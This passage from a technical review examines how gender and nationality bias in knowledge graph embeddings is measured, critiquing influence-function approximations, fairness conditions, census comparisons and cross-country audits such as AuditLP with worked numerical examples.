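The gap compares different people. Female engineers may also differ from male engineers in their employers, countries or awards, and any of these could affect the error. Du and colleagues therefore defined a score for each individual, which depends on what would happen if only that person's recorded gender changed and the whole model were trained again:

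individual score = error if recorded as female − error if recorded as male

A positive score means that the person's profession would be harder to predict if the graph listed the person as a woman.

Directly calculating the effect of changing each singer's gender in turn would take more than two years, because each change requires a new training run of about 40 minutes on a single graphics processor. The researchers instead estimated the effect with influence functions.

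### How influence functions work

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted influence functions, an old statistical technique, to modern machine learning. Training adjusts the parameters (here, all the numbers in the vectors) to minimize the average loss, a penalty for errors. Each training example pulls the parameters in some direction, and at the minimum these pulls cancel out. Removing one example upsets the balance, so the parameters move.

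How far they move depends on two things: the strength of the removed example's pull, which is its gradient, and how steeply the total loss rises when the parameters shift, which is its curvature. A matrix called the Hessian holds the curvature for every pair of parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training examples. For n examples, the estimate is

change in parameters ≈ (1/n) × inverse Hessian × gradient of the removed example

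For instance, if a model's only parameter is chosen to minimize the average squared distance from the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, it equals their mean, 4. The gradient for the number 10 is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, and the curvature is 2. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the parameter by −12 / (5 × 2) = −1.2, to 2.8, but the mean of the other four numbers is 2.5. The predicted change is too small because the formula ignores the curvature that the 10 contributed, which is a significant share of the total when there are only five examples. With a million examples, the error would be negligible.

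The formula treats replacing an example as removing one and adding another. If a 0 replaces the 10, removing the 10 contributes −1.2 and adding the 0 contributes −0.8, so the prediction is 2.0, which is exactly right. Changing a person's recorded gender likewise removes the triple with "female" and adds the one with "male". Multiplying the resulting change in the parameters by the gradient of a person's error gives the change in that error.

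### A cheap approximation

FB5M has 4.9 million entities, so vectors of 200 numbers give the model nearly a billion parameters. The full Hessian would have about a billion billion entries. Du and colleagues derived its expected entries from TransE's loss and kept only the diagonal, which describes how the loss curves as each entity's vector changes on its own. They argue that a person may appear in many triples but usually shares only one with any particular other entity, so the ignored entries should be small.

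With this simplification, each entity's curvature is a single number, c:

c = number of triples the entity appears in − average number per entity

The subtraction arises because training also pushes random entities apart when it makes false triples. In FB5M, the average is about nine. If u is the vector for "male" minus the vector for "female", the estimated individual score becomes

−(4/c) (h + r − p) · u

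The published formula also divides by the number of triples in the graph. This looks like a mistake, because that number should cancel out, and dividing by 22 million would make the scores far smaller than the ones in the paper's charts. The division changes everyone's score by the same factor, so comparisons between people are still valid.

To see what c does, suppose that Ann and Ben, the invented people from the earlier comparison of score functions, are both bankers. The product (h + r − p) · u is −0.35 for Ann and 0.20 for Ben.

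| Person | Triples | c | Individual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 29 | 20 | 0.070 |
| Ann | 209 | 200 | 0.007 |
| Ben | 29 | 20 | −0.040 |
| Ben | 209 | 200 | −0.004 |

Gender has a tenth of the effect when the person has ten times the surplus of facts, a sensible property that the update-based score lacks.

The two measures are otherwise nearly the same. The approximation moves only the person's own vector, so the individual score is in effect an update-based score with a shorter step for well-documented people. The formula therefore captures little of the full retraining that was meant to distinguish the score from the method of Fisher and colleagues.

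People with few triples cause a more serious problem. Someone with five triples has a c of about −4, which reverses the sign of the score, and someone with nine has a c close to zero, which makes the score very large. Because c can be zero or negative, Du and colleagues add a positive constant to it, but they don't report its size. The scores of these people may therefore depend heavily on the constant, and they are also the people for whom recorded gender should matter most.

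### Which facts drive the gap

The same method can estimate how an occupation's gap would change if a particular triple were removed. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) had already used influence functions to look for the sources of bias in word vectors. In a graph, the sources are single facts, which are easier to inspect than documents.

Du and colleagues found that the most influential triples usually state someone's profession. For singers, profession triples, including copies stored in the reverse direction, made up 74% of the 1% of triples whose removal would push the gap furthest towards men, and 78% of the 1% whose removal would push it furthest towards women. The paper doesn't say what share of all the relevant triples state a profession, so there is no baseline for these figures. The diagonal approximation gives zero influence to any triple that contains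 neither the occupation nor someone who holds it, so it can't detect longer chains, such as a fact about a college that affects its graduates and, through them, a profession.

The triples whose removal would push the gap towards men mostly concern women, and those whose removal would push it towards women mostly concern men. Much of this follows from the definition of the gap. A fact about a woman's profession helps the model fit her, so removing it increases the average error for women. Group size also matters, because each female soldier accounts for 1/78 of the women's average and each male soldier for 1/3,110 of the men's. The same change in one person's error therefore has about 40 times the effect if that person is a woman.

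Triples about people with few recorded facts had more influence than triples about well-connected people, which had almost none. Du and colleagues suspect that a vector that must fit many facts fits each one less well and so has less effect on each. A simpler explanation is that their formula divides by c. The pattern is plausible for TransE, just as one number has little effect on a mean of hundreds, but only retraining could show that the approximation didn't produce it.

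### The check against retraining

To test their estimates for whole groups of triples, Du and colleagues removed between 500 and 5,000 influential triples for each occupation, in steps of 500, and retrained TransE from scratch each time. They compared the actual gap with the sum of the estimated changes. Across occupations, the correlation ranged from 0.975 for physicians to almost exactly 1 for singers and artists.

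This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so the estimated change grows with every step, and any steady change in the real gap will correlate strongly with it. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 have a correlation of 0.97 with their own squares. Correlation also does not measure whether the estimated and real changes are similar in size. For mathematicians, the estimated fall in the gap exceeds 0.15 on the paper's chart, but the real gap fell by no more than about 0.05.

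Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, also found that influence estimates ranked effects well but got their sizes wrong. When they removed up to a quarter of the training data from simpler models, the rank correlations between estimated and actual effects were mostly around 0.9 or higher, even when the errors were large. Their estimates were usually too small, while those for TransE seem to be several times too large. The check therefore supports using influence to choose which facts to remove, as Du and colleagues did in one of their debiasing trials, but not treating its estimates as the actual sizes of the effects.

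It also doesn't cover the individual score, because Du and colleagues never changed someone's gender and retrained the model. The effect of a single change is harder to estimate than that of a large removal. In an experiment with a small neural network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that the effect of removing one example was almost lost in the variation between training runs and became visible only after averaging over many runs. Changing a person's gender should have a clearer effect on that person's own error, especially if their record is short, but this needs testing. A hundred such tests would take less than three days at the speed Du and colleagues report.

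There are also theoretical reasons for caution. The standard formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss rises in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that neural networks usually violate this assumption, and the negative values of c show that TransE can too. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adds that influence functions implicitly start retraining from the finished parameters, whereas the individual score is defined using a newly trained model.

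### Comparison with the US census

Du and colleagues tested whether their measures detect gender bias by comparing them with the proportions of men and women in American occupations in 2018. They took the proportions from census data and matched the census occupations to those in Freebase by hand. The p-values they report imply that about 38 occupations matched. The table shows the correlation of each measure with the log proportion of men in an occupation.

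| Measure | Plain average over people | Men and women weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Update-based score | 0.470 | 0.590 |
| Individual score | 0.480 | 0.610 |
| Prediction-error gap | not applicable | 0.668 |

There are too few occupations to rank the measures reliably. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.44 to 0.81 for the gap's correlation and about 0.36 to 0.78 for the individual score's. Adjusting for the number of facts gave a correlation only 0.01 or 0.02 higher than the update-based score's.

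The plain average of the individual scores also agreed poorly with the gap, with a correlation of about 0.27. The correlation rose to about 0.50 when Du and colleagues averaged women and men separately and added the two averages. Weighting the two groups equally can easily change the sign. If the 466 female nurses averaged 0.001 and the 36 male nurses averaged −0.003, the plain average would be 0.0007, but the sum of the two averages would be −0.002.

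Du and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in people's surroundings in the graph. They found that women's individual scores were mostly positive, while men's varied more widely. The formula may explain part of this more simply. Suppose again that female holders are at −0.2 along the gender direction and male holders at 0.2, with u of length 1 and c = 20. If the profession is at 0.05, slightly towards the men, each woman scores 0.05 and each man −0.03. If it is at −0.05, each woman scores 0.03 and each man −0.05. Women have positive scores even when the profession leans female, because a step towards "male" brings them closer to a profession that lies between the two groups.

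Adding the averages for women and men cancels out the two groups' positions, leaving 0.02 in the first case and −0.02 in the second. These values depend only on the profession's position. In this example, the equally weighted score is the profession's projection on the gender direction, rescaled. Du and colleagues had argued that a plain projection may not suit TransE, but they left it out of the census comparison, so their results don't show that either of their measures improves on it.

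### Unfairness or real gender ratios?

The census correlations show that the measures reflect real gender differences across occupations. But a count of the men and women in each Freebase occupation would probably correlate with the census too, and the paper doesn't report that baseline. Across the six hand-picked occupations in the first table, the gap has a correlation of about 0.92 with the log ratio of men to women in the graph. The correlation across all occupations could be much lower, but this result suggests that a simple count could explain much of what the gap measures.

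van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, describe two checks from psychology that help here. A good measure should agree with other measures of the same thing, and it should not agree too closely with measures of something else. The census comparison is an attempt at the first check. The second would require showing that the gap isn't simply a gender ratio. They also warn that workforce statistics are an imperfect substitute for stereotypes, since people may think of a job as male even if most of the people doing it are women.

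The source of the gender ratios used to measure bias can change the result. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) examined language models that predict occupations. One measure of bias in the predictions correlated with the gender information inside the models when the researchers used gender ratios from the training data, but not when they used real-world ratios.

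*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) had already applied a better test to word vectors. It predicted the vectors' bias from crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped occupations were and from women's actual share of each occupation. The ratings remained strongly associated with the bias, but the actual shares added nothing significant, so the vectors reflected more than employment figures. The same regression could be run on the prediction-error gap, using ratings, census shares and the ratios in Freebase. If the ratings explained nothing beyond the ratios, the gap would be measuring representation in the graph.

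Some evidence suggests that embeddings don't simply copy the data. Das and colleagues ranked occupations by their recorded gender ratios and again by a measure of embedding bias, and the top 20 differed noticeably. But random variation between training runs would also produce differences, and a departure from the recorded ratio isn't necessarily a stereotype. For example, the female lean of "animator" doesn't match a familiar stereotype.

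Agreement with real gender ratios doesn't make the gap harmless. If a model predicts the jobs of female engineers less accurately, this could disadvantage them even if the only cause is that there are few of them. Showing this kind of unfairness requires evidence that the predictions are worse, but it doesn't require census data.

### Errors on facts the model has already seen

Someone who uses link prediction to complete a graph needs to know how well the model will predict missing professions. The gap doesn't show this directly, because Du and colleagues averaged the errors over everyone recorded with an occupation and describe no facts held back from training. It therefore measures how closely the model fits professions it was trained on.

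The difference matters when people have few recorded facts. If a woman's only recorded facts are her gender and that she is an animator, the model can place her vector very close to where "animator" requires it. If a famous man has 200 recorded facts, his vector must fit all of them, so his error may be larger. By this measure, the model would then be biased in favour of the woman. But if both professions were missing, the model would have almost nothing from which to predict hers, while it might infer his from his employers and awards. Shorter records for women could explain the result for animators, but the paper doesn't give the figures needed to check.

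A smaller error also doesn't guarantee a better prediction, because link prediction depends on rank. Suppose a female engineer has an error of 0.5 for "engineer" and 0.9 for the next-best profession, while a male engineer has errors of 0.4 and 0.45. The man's error for "engineer" is smaller, but the model ranks "engineer" first for both, with a wider margin for the woman.

Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction*, tested TransE on Wikidata facts that it hadn't trained on. It predicted occupations correctly about 4% of the time for both men and women. With accuracy this low, the tiny difference between the two groups is little evidence about fairness, but the result does show that a model can fit its training facts and still predict new ones badly.

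### What one changed fact leaves in place

Du and colleagues argue that the individual score is causal because everything except gender stays the same. This is true of the hypothetical experiment in the narrow sense that any difference in the error must come from the changed triple. But the triple is only a label, and much of what a graph records about a woman depends on her being a woman. Changing only the triple could leave the graph describing a man who attended a women's college, played for a women's team or won a prize for best actress.

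The score therefore measures the effect of changing the gender label while the facts that usually accompany it stay the same. If those facts already indicate that someone is a woman, changing the label may have little effect on the prediction, and the score could be near zero even when womanhood is strongly associated with the profession. The score could also overstate the association, because the gender direction reflects some of the differences between men's and women's jobs.

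An experiment could also change the facts that accompany a person's gender, but someone would have to decide which ones count as part of gender. A women's football team seems an easy case, but a nursing school with mostly female graduates is much harder, because its name is also legitimate evidence that a person is a nurse.

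## Fairness measures for predicted professions, and how far the measures agree

The prediction-error gap and the update-based score both use a model's internal scores, but people who use a model to fill in missing professions see only its predictions. Machine learning researchers have several standard conditions for checking whether predictions are fair across groups. Keidar and colleagues applied some of these conditions to knowledge graph embeddings in 2021, and Schwertmann and colleagues did the same for gender in 2023. Their results depend heavily on which condition they used and how they averaged the scores.

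### Four fairness conditions

Each condition compares a model's predictions for two groups. For men, women and the profession of engineer, the conditions are:

- Demographic parity holds if the model predicts "engineer" for the same share of men as of women. The true professions don't matter.
- Predictive parity holds if the model's "engineer" predictions are right equally often for men and women. The share that is right is the model's precision.
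- Equal opportunity holds if the model identifies the same share of the true engineers in each group. This share is its recall.
- Equalised odds requires equal opportunity and also equal false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of people who aren't engineers for whom the model wrongly predicts "engineer".

Suppose a graph has 1,000 men, 200 of them engineers, and 1,000 women, 100 of them engineers. Three hypothetical models make the same predictions for the men but different ones for the women.

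| Group and model | Predicted engineers | Correct | Share predicted | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, all models | 200 | 160 | 20% | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Women, model A | 100 | 80 | 10% | 80% | 80% | 2.2% |
| Women, model B | 125 | 80 | 12.5% | 64% | 80% | 5% |
| Women, model C | 200 | 90 | 20% | 45% | 90% | 12.2% |

Model A satisfies predictive parity and equal opportunity. Model B satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds. Model C satisfies only demographic parity, and does so by wrongly predicting "engineer" for 110 women.

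No useful model could satisfy all four conditions here. Even a perfect one would violate demographic parity, because it would predict "engineer" for 20% of men and 10% of women. Predictive parity and equalised odds also conflict, because

false positive rate = (engineers ÷ non-engineers) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

The first factor is 0.25 for men and 0.11 for women. If precision and recall are the same for both groups, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false predictions or finds no engineers. Predictive parity and equal opportunity can still hold together in non-trivial cases, as Model A shows. Schwertmann and colleagues say they can't, and cite as proof a theorem about the conflict between equal precision, equal recall and equal false positive rates.

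Bad predictions can satisfy demographic parity better than good ones. In an example from Keidar and colleagues, every photographer in a graph is Christian, so an accurate classifier would be far from demographic parity and a random one close to it. They consider demographic parity useful when the true labels are themselves biased. This is a reasonable concern with Wikidata, which includes only the engineers someone chose to add.

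### Scores for three relations in Freebase

Keidar and colleagues objected that researchers had been choosing by hand which attributes to debias, because a researcher who looks only at gender and religion may miss a bias connected with a postcode or a given name. Their framework can score any relation that describes people, and a person then uses the resulting table to decide what to debias. The published tables cover only common relations, three for FB15k-237 and six for Wikidata5m, a larger benchmark drawn from Wikidata. Neither table includes religion or ethnicity.

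The experiments used four embedding models: TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and RotatE, which treats a relation as a rotation. A classifier then predicted each person's profession from their finished vector. It chose among the five most common professions in FB15k-237, or the ten most common in Wikidata5m, plus "other". The main text describes the classifier as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, but the appendix describes a small neural network for Wikidata5m.

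The demographic parity distance measures how much predicted professions differ between people of one nationality and everyone else. It is the sum, over all professions, of the absolute difference between the shares of the two groups predicted to have that profession. It ranges from 0 to 2, and half of it is the share of one group's predictions that would have to change for the two groups to match. The distances were then averaged over all nationalities.

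| Measure | Relation | TransE | DistMult | ComplEx | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity distance | gender | 0.127 | 0.191 | 0.177 | 0.182 |
| Demographic parity distance | languages | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.201 | 0.211 |
| Demographic parity distance | nationality | 0.280 | 0.289 | 0.361 | 0.277 |
| "Predictive parity" distance | gender | 0.037 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| "Predictive parity" distance | languages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
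| "Predictive parity" distance | nationality | 0.267 | 0.215 | 0.296 | 0.368 |
| Update-based score | gender | 1.566 | 0.208 | 0.047 | 0.010 |
| Update-based score | languages | 0.824 | 0.077 | 0.293 | 0.012 |
| Update-based score | nationality | 0.724 | 0.076 | 0.289 | 0.007 |

The demographic parity distance is lowest for gender and highest for nationality in all four models, so Keidar and colleagues suggest looking into debiasing nationality. They think the bias may come from the data or the classifier, since the embedding model makes little difference. The paper doesn't give the same distance for people's recorded professions, which would show how much of the difference was already in the data. The classifier was weak, with about 50% accuracy and an average recall of about a third across the six categories.

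The "predictive parity" scores are misnamed. The paper describes them as comparisons of precision, but its formula calculates recall, the share of people with a profession whom the classifier labels correctly, so the scores measure equal opportunity. This mistake could change the conclusion. In the engineer example, model B has no gap in recall but a gap of 16 percentage points in precision.

The zeros for languages are also suspicious. Even a perfectly fair classifier would show small differences in recall by chance, so four exact zeros may mean that the test data had too few people to compare.

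### Names and playing positions in Wikidata5m

The next table gives the range of scores across the four models for Wikidata5m, with the second measure under its correct name.

| Relation | Demographic parity distance | Equal opportunity distance |
|---|---|---|
| position played or speciality | 1.11–1.26 | 0.06–0.14 |
| sport | 0.64–0.78 | 0 |
| given name | 0.51–0.63 | 0.09–0.11 |
| country of citizenship | 0.52–0.55 | 0.07–0.09 |
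| languages spoken | 0.46–0.57 | 0.07–0.14 |
| place of birth | 0.47–0.52 | 0.02–0.08 |

The "position played" relation has by far the highest demographic parity distance, because position legitimately helps predict profession. Someone recorded as a goalkeeper, for example, is very likely to be a footballer, and a good classifier should use that fact. Keidar and colleagues say that users might choose not to debias this relation or the "sport" relation.

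Kraft and Usbeck misreport this result in their survey. They write that position played was the relation most consistently biased by gender, but the score compares people who play different positions, not men and women. Wikidata5m couldn't have supported a useful gender comparison anyway, because it describes about 1.5 million people and Schwertmann and colleagues found only 384 facts about their gender.

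Keidar and colleagues suggest that a user might debias only given name, because a person's name shouldn't normally affect their occupation. The suggestion rests mainly on that judgement rather than on the scores, which are only slightly higher for given name than for citizenship. With RotatE, the demographic parity distance is lower for given name. Names usually indicate gender, and often country and generation. The graph contains almost no gender facts, so given names may be one of the main ways gender enters the vectors. Comparing men's names with women's names could show how much of the apparent name bias is gender bias.

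### How much of the nationality score is chance?

Averaging over many nationalities can inflate the demographic parity distance. The measure uses absolute differences, so random differences between groups can't cancel out. These random differences are larger in small groups, and Keidar and colleagues kept any group with at least ten people in the test data.

The table shows the average distance that chance alone would produce between one nationality and the much larger group of everyone else if nationality had no effect and the classifier predicted each of its six categories equally often.

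| People with the nationality | Demographic parity distance expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |

The published scores for nationality in FB15k-237 are between 0.277 and 0.361. Groups of about 40 people could produce the lower end of that range by chance, even without bias, but the paper doesn't give the group sizes. Chance would produce somewhat lower scores if the predictions were unevenly spread. It should also add much less to the gender score, because gender has far fewer values and therefore much larger groups. The agreement between the four models doesn't rule out chance, because the groups are the same size in each.

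Summing over professions makes the problem worse because each profession adds its own random difference. If the categories were equally common and the groups were the same size, chance would add about 40% more with 11 categories, as in Wikidata5m, than with six. So the higher scores for Wikidata5m don't show that its vectors are more biased than those for FB15k-237.

The equal opportunity scores should be even less reliable, because they depend only on people who actually have the profession. If a nationality has ten people in the test data and only one is an actor, recall for actors of that nationality is either 0% or 100%. This may be why the score for nationality is so much higher than the score for gender.

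Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six common ways of summarizing differences in a model's performance between groups. They simulated 5,000 people, divided equally into five to 150 groups. All six measures overestimated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. In an income prediction model trained on US census data, recall seemed to vary clearly by race and by age, but after they corrected for sampling error, the data were compatible with no variation.

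Their correction subtracts an estimate of the average sampling variance from the observed variance between groups, because the expected observed variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance. For the nationality scores, a simpler check would be to shuffle people's nationalities many times, recalculating the distance each time, and compare the published score with the results.

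### Disagreement with the update-based score

The update-based score ranks the relations differently from model to model. Gender has the highest score for TransE and DistMult, while languages have the highest for ComplEx and RotatE. Keidar and colleagues suggest that the measure is more sensitive to the embedding model because it uses that model's score function. For the same reason, Kraft and Usbeck recommend using the measure only to compare biases within one type of embedding.

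Part of the disagreement may come from a faulty ComplEx model. Its hits@1, hits@3 and hits@10 are all 0.183, which would mean that the correct answer was always either ranked first or outside the top ten. That is very unlikely, so something probably went wrong in training, testing or reporting. In all three other models, nationality has the lowest update-based score but the highest demographic parity distance, so the two measures disagree about nationality more consistently than the models disagree with each other.

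The averaging could explain some of this. Chance inflates the demographic parity distance for nationality, while positive and negative changes can cancel in the update-based formula as printed. The update-based score also depends on vector lengths, which may differ between genders and nationalities.

The measures also capture different things. In the earlier example, the model had memorized everyone's profession and gender had no influence on the scores, so the update-based score would be zero. But the model would still violate demographic parity, because it would predict "military commander" for 10% of men and no women. Conversely, a step towards "male" could raise the score for "engineer" without changing anyone's top-ranked profession, which is the one the model predicts.

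Keidar and colleagues published the five professions with the highest update-based scores in each direction. This is their comparison of England and the United States with TransE.

| Country | Professions most associated with it, with scores |
|---|---|
| England | mathematician (0.0160), biologist (0.0158), football player (0.0133), physician (0.0105), scientist (0.0100) |
| United States | television director (0.0250), television producer (0.0227), screenwriter (0.0222), radio personality (0.0214), actor (0.0207) |

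They see a possible historical stereotype of English scientists and American entertainers. The pattern is fairly stable, since "mathematician" is in the English top five for all four models. But they don't report how many English and American people have each profession. FB15k-237 contains only well-connected entities, so it may simply include many famous English scientists and many Americans who worked in film and television.

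Some of the other lists look like noise. "Prime Minister of Canada" is among the five most female professions for ComplEx and DistMult, and among the five most associated with speaking Hindi for TransE, DistMult and RotatE.

### Disagreement between the fairness conditions

Schwertmann and colleagues applied the conditions directly to link prediction, counting the top-ranked occupation as the prediction. They defined predictive parity and equal opportunity correctly. Demographic parity compares the share of all men predicted to have an occupation with the share of all women predicted to have it, but their scores seem to be the shares of men and women among the people predicted to have the occupation, because the two figures add up to 1.

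The choice of definition makes a large difference for politicians. The paper's most accurate model, which also uses text descriptions, predicted a group of politicians that was 15% women, a gap of 70 percentage points between men and women by the paper's measure. But women were also about 15% of the people in the test (149 of 1,020), so the model predicted "politician" for men and women at almost the same rate, which nearly satisfies the usual definition of demographic parity.

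For the same model, average precision was slightly higher for men (0.51 versus 0.49), while average recall was higher for women (0.43 versus 0.31). Women are therefore the disadvantaged group under predictive parity, which compares precision, and men are under equal opportunity, which compares recall. The test data are too limited to tell whether this disagreement would recur. They include only one female footballer and no female screenwriters, yet each occupation counts equally in the averages.

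### Differences inside broad groups

Demographic parity can also hold between two broad groups when prediction rates differ within them. Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, studied this in networks of people, where models predict links such as friendships. Researchers often compare links between people of the same gender with links between men and women. Suppose a model predicts 60 of 100 possible links between men, 20 of 100 between women and 80 of 200 between a man and a woman. The rate is 40% for both same-gender and mixed links, so demographic parity holds, even though the model predicts links between men at three times the rate of links between women.

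Demographic parity also ignores the order of the predictions. Mattos and colleagues therefore prefer a measure that compares the mix of links up to each position in the ranking with the mix in the original graph, giving the top positions the most weight. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, corrected errors in the released code and confirmed that this measure detects differences that demographic parity misses. They caution that a good score shows only agreement with the original graph, which may be biased.

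Neither team tested a knowledge graph, but the first problem applies to professions whenever researchers merge nationalities. In Sasaki's comparison of Westerners with non-Westerners, for example, opposite errors for Indians and Nigerians could cancel out. Scoring each nationality separately would reveal these errors, but chance differences would be larger because the groups would be smaller.

### Measures without a stated concept of bias

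Kraft and Usbeck argue that researchers have barely validated most measures of bias in graph embeddings. They want evidence of construct validity, meaning that a measure captures the concept it is meant to. This requires a clear definition of the concept, but they found that most papers had no clear working definition of social bias. Most also didn't separate bias already present in the data from bias that the algorithm adds. Only Du and colleagues had compared their measures with real-world inequality, using the US census.

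The survey also says that a measure of gender bias must cover all relevant aspects, including nonbinary gender and the difference between hostile and benevolent sexism. No single score is likely to meet that standard. A more practical approach would be to make a narrower claim for each measure, such as that it detects lower recall for women, and test that claim.

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and the update-based score measure different concepts, so their disagreement over nationality doesn't show that any of them is wrong. A researcher has to decide which harm matters before choosing among them. If the concern is that a graph-completion program will miss the professions of female engineers, the relevant measure is recall on facts the model hasn't seen, even if demographic parity gives the opposite result.

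## Comparisons across countries, model types and applications

Researchers have used these measures to compare gender bias between countries and between types of model, and a few have looked for its effects in applications. The boldest conclusions come from the comparisons between countries, but the evidence for them is some of the weakest.

### One set of vectors, 13 places

For *Diversity matters*, Das and colleagues collected Wikidata's records of people from 12 countries and the Arabian Peninsula, which they treated as one place. The combined graph had 2.2 million entities and 22 million triples. It covered 426,281 Americans with 1,886 occupations, but only 3,220 Kenyans with 100 occupations. They trained TransE and ComplEx on the whole graph, then used the update-based score to list the most male and most female occupations in each place.

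The two models' top-20 lists for the United States, Britain and Germany had no occupation in common for either gender. Kenya's lists overlapped far more, mostly because they included most of the available occupations. Two lists of 80 drawn from the same 100 occupations must share at least 60. The table compares the published overlaps with those expected from randomly drawn lists. Overlap is the number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

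| Place | Occupations | Overlap of two random top 80s | TransE and ComplEx, male lists | TransE and ComplEx, female lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 100 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Arabia | 200 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| South Africa | 290 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| India | 430 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Japan | 683 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Germany | 1,183 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| United States | 1,886 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

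In 11 of the 13 places, the two models' lists of male occupations overlap no more than random lists would. Their lists of female occupations overlap more than random lists would everywhere except Kenya, though the overlap is still small. The lists that Fisher and colleagues published for FB3M show the same pattern but overlap much more. Training may explain the difference, since Fisher's team used 1,000 false triples for each true one, while Das's team used ten for TransE and three for ComplEx.

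Das and colleagues also compared each model's ranking with a ranking by Bourli's gap in the data. Their measure of disagreement reached 0.18 for American men with TransE, about the value expected for two unrelated rankings. They conclude that the embedding algorithms add biases beyond those in the data. But Bourli's gap favours common occupations and the update-based score doesn't, so the two rankings could differ even if the vectors reproduced the data perfectly.

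A more basic problem with the comparison between countries is that a ComplEx score doesn't depend on the person, so each country's list is one worldwide ranking minus the occupations that the country lacks. "Sitarist" appears for India and "Islamic jurist" for Arabia because other countries seldom have both a man and a woman recorded in those occupations. Kenya's lists are the least like other countries' because a top 20 drawn from 100 occupations includes some far down the worldwide ranking. According to the abstract, ComplEx is more robust than TransE to the choice of country, but the ComplEx lists mostly vary more. The American male list has an average overlap with other countries' lists of 0.15 for ComplEx and 0.32 for TransE.

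### Hidden occupations in 21 places

Das, Soni and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2025 framework, AuditLP, by training separate vectors for each of 21 places and testing predictions instead of scores.

1. Take each occupation that has at least two men and two women in a country. Hide the occupation of half of those people, keeping the balance of men and women.
2. Train embeddings on the rest of that country's graph.
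3. Give a small neural network the vectors for a person, the "occupation" relation and an occupation, and train it to say whether the person has that occupation. Half of the examples are hidden true facts. The other half pair the occupation with someone who doesn't have it.
4. Train on 80% of these examples. On the remaining 20%, compare the true positive rate (recall) and the false positive rate for men and women in each occupation.

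The study used four embedding models. TransE and DistMult appeared in earlier sections. CompGCN is a neural network that combines information from neighbouring entities, and GeKC turns an embedding model into a generative one. The table gives averages over all occupations and places, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | True positive rate, men | True positive rate, women | False positive rate, men | False positive rate, women |
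|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.90 (0.09) | 0.86 (0.10) | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.16 (0.10) |
| DistMult | 0.84 (0.09) | 0.83 (0.08) | 0.17 (0.14) | 0.20 (0.13) |
| CompGCN | 0.85 (0.04) | 0.85 (0.05) | 0.13 (0.03) | 0.13 (0.04) |
| GeKC | 0.90 (0.09) | 0.81 (0.09) | 0.07 (0.03) | 0.07 (0.04) |

The standard deviations are large compared with most of the gaps between men and women. If they describe variation between the 21 places, the nine-point gap for GeKC is about three standard errors and probably real, and the four-point gap for TransE is about 1.4 standard errors and could be due to chance. Comparing men and women within each place would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report the spread of those differences.

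These rates also come from an easy task, in which the classifier answers yes or no about one occupation and half of the correct answers are yes. When Schwertmann and colleagues had TransE choose among all the entities in a graph, it found the right occupation for only 9% of men and 5% of women.

The results for age were similar. Das, Soni and colleagues compared people aged 19 to 45 with people aged 60 to 90. GeKC had a true positive rate of 0.92 for the younger group and 0.88 for the older group, while TransE had 0.87 and 0.85. In almost every place, boxers and tennis players were "young-biased" and computer scientists were "old-biased".

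### How an occupation gets its label

AuditLP classifies an occupation as male-biased if the true positive rate for men exceeds the rate for women by at least a set threshold. If the true positive rates are equal, the occupation is still male-biased if the false positive rate is sufficiently higher for men. The rules for female-biased occupations mirror these. An occupation is neutral if both gaps are below 0.01.

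By these rules, real estate broker is male-biased in the United States, and pornographic actor is female-biased in both the United States and Germany. "Male-biased" usually means that the classifier recognises men in the occupation more reliably than women, so nursing could be labelled male-biased even if the vectors associate it strongly with women.

Many of the labels must be noise, because the test groups are tiny. Hiding half of the people and testing on a fifth of those leaves about one person in ten. Suppose a country has 40 male and 10 female engineers, so the test includes four men and one woman, and the classifier has a 90% chance of recognising each of them. The recognition rates for men and women will differ in 41% of cases, making the label female-biased in 31% and male-biased in 10%. Female bias is more common because the classifier is more likely to recognise the one woman than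 all four men. In a male-dominated occupation, chance alone can therefore make the classifier appear to favour women.

The thresholds don't filter out this noise, because they come from the same data. For gender, the threshold is the mean of the differences between men's and women's rates, minus one standard deviation. For age, it is the mean plus one standard deviation. Das, Soni and colleagues presumably used the size of each difference without its sign, since otherwise the gender threshold could easily be negative. If the differences were purely normally distributed noise, the gender rule would label about 85% of occupations as biased, and the age rule about 16%. The paper doesn't justify its choice of thresholds, even though the number of occupations labeled as biased depends heavily on it.

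### Global North and Global South, or large and small graphs

The paper's main claim is that its results separate the Global North from the Global South. For each place, Das, Soni and colleagues counted the occupations that met each of five conditions: the two for male bias, the two for female bias and the one for neutrality. They treated each place's five counts as a vector and used a clustering algorithm to sort the vectors into two or three groups.

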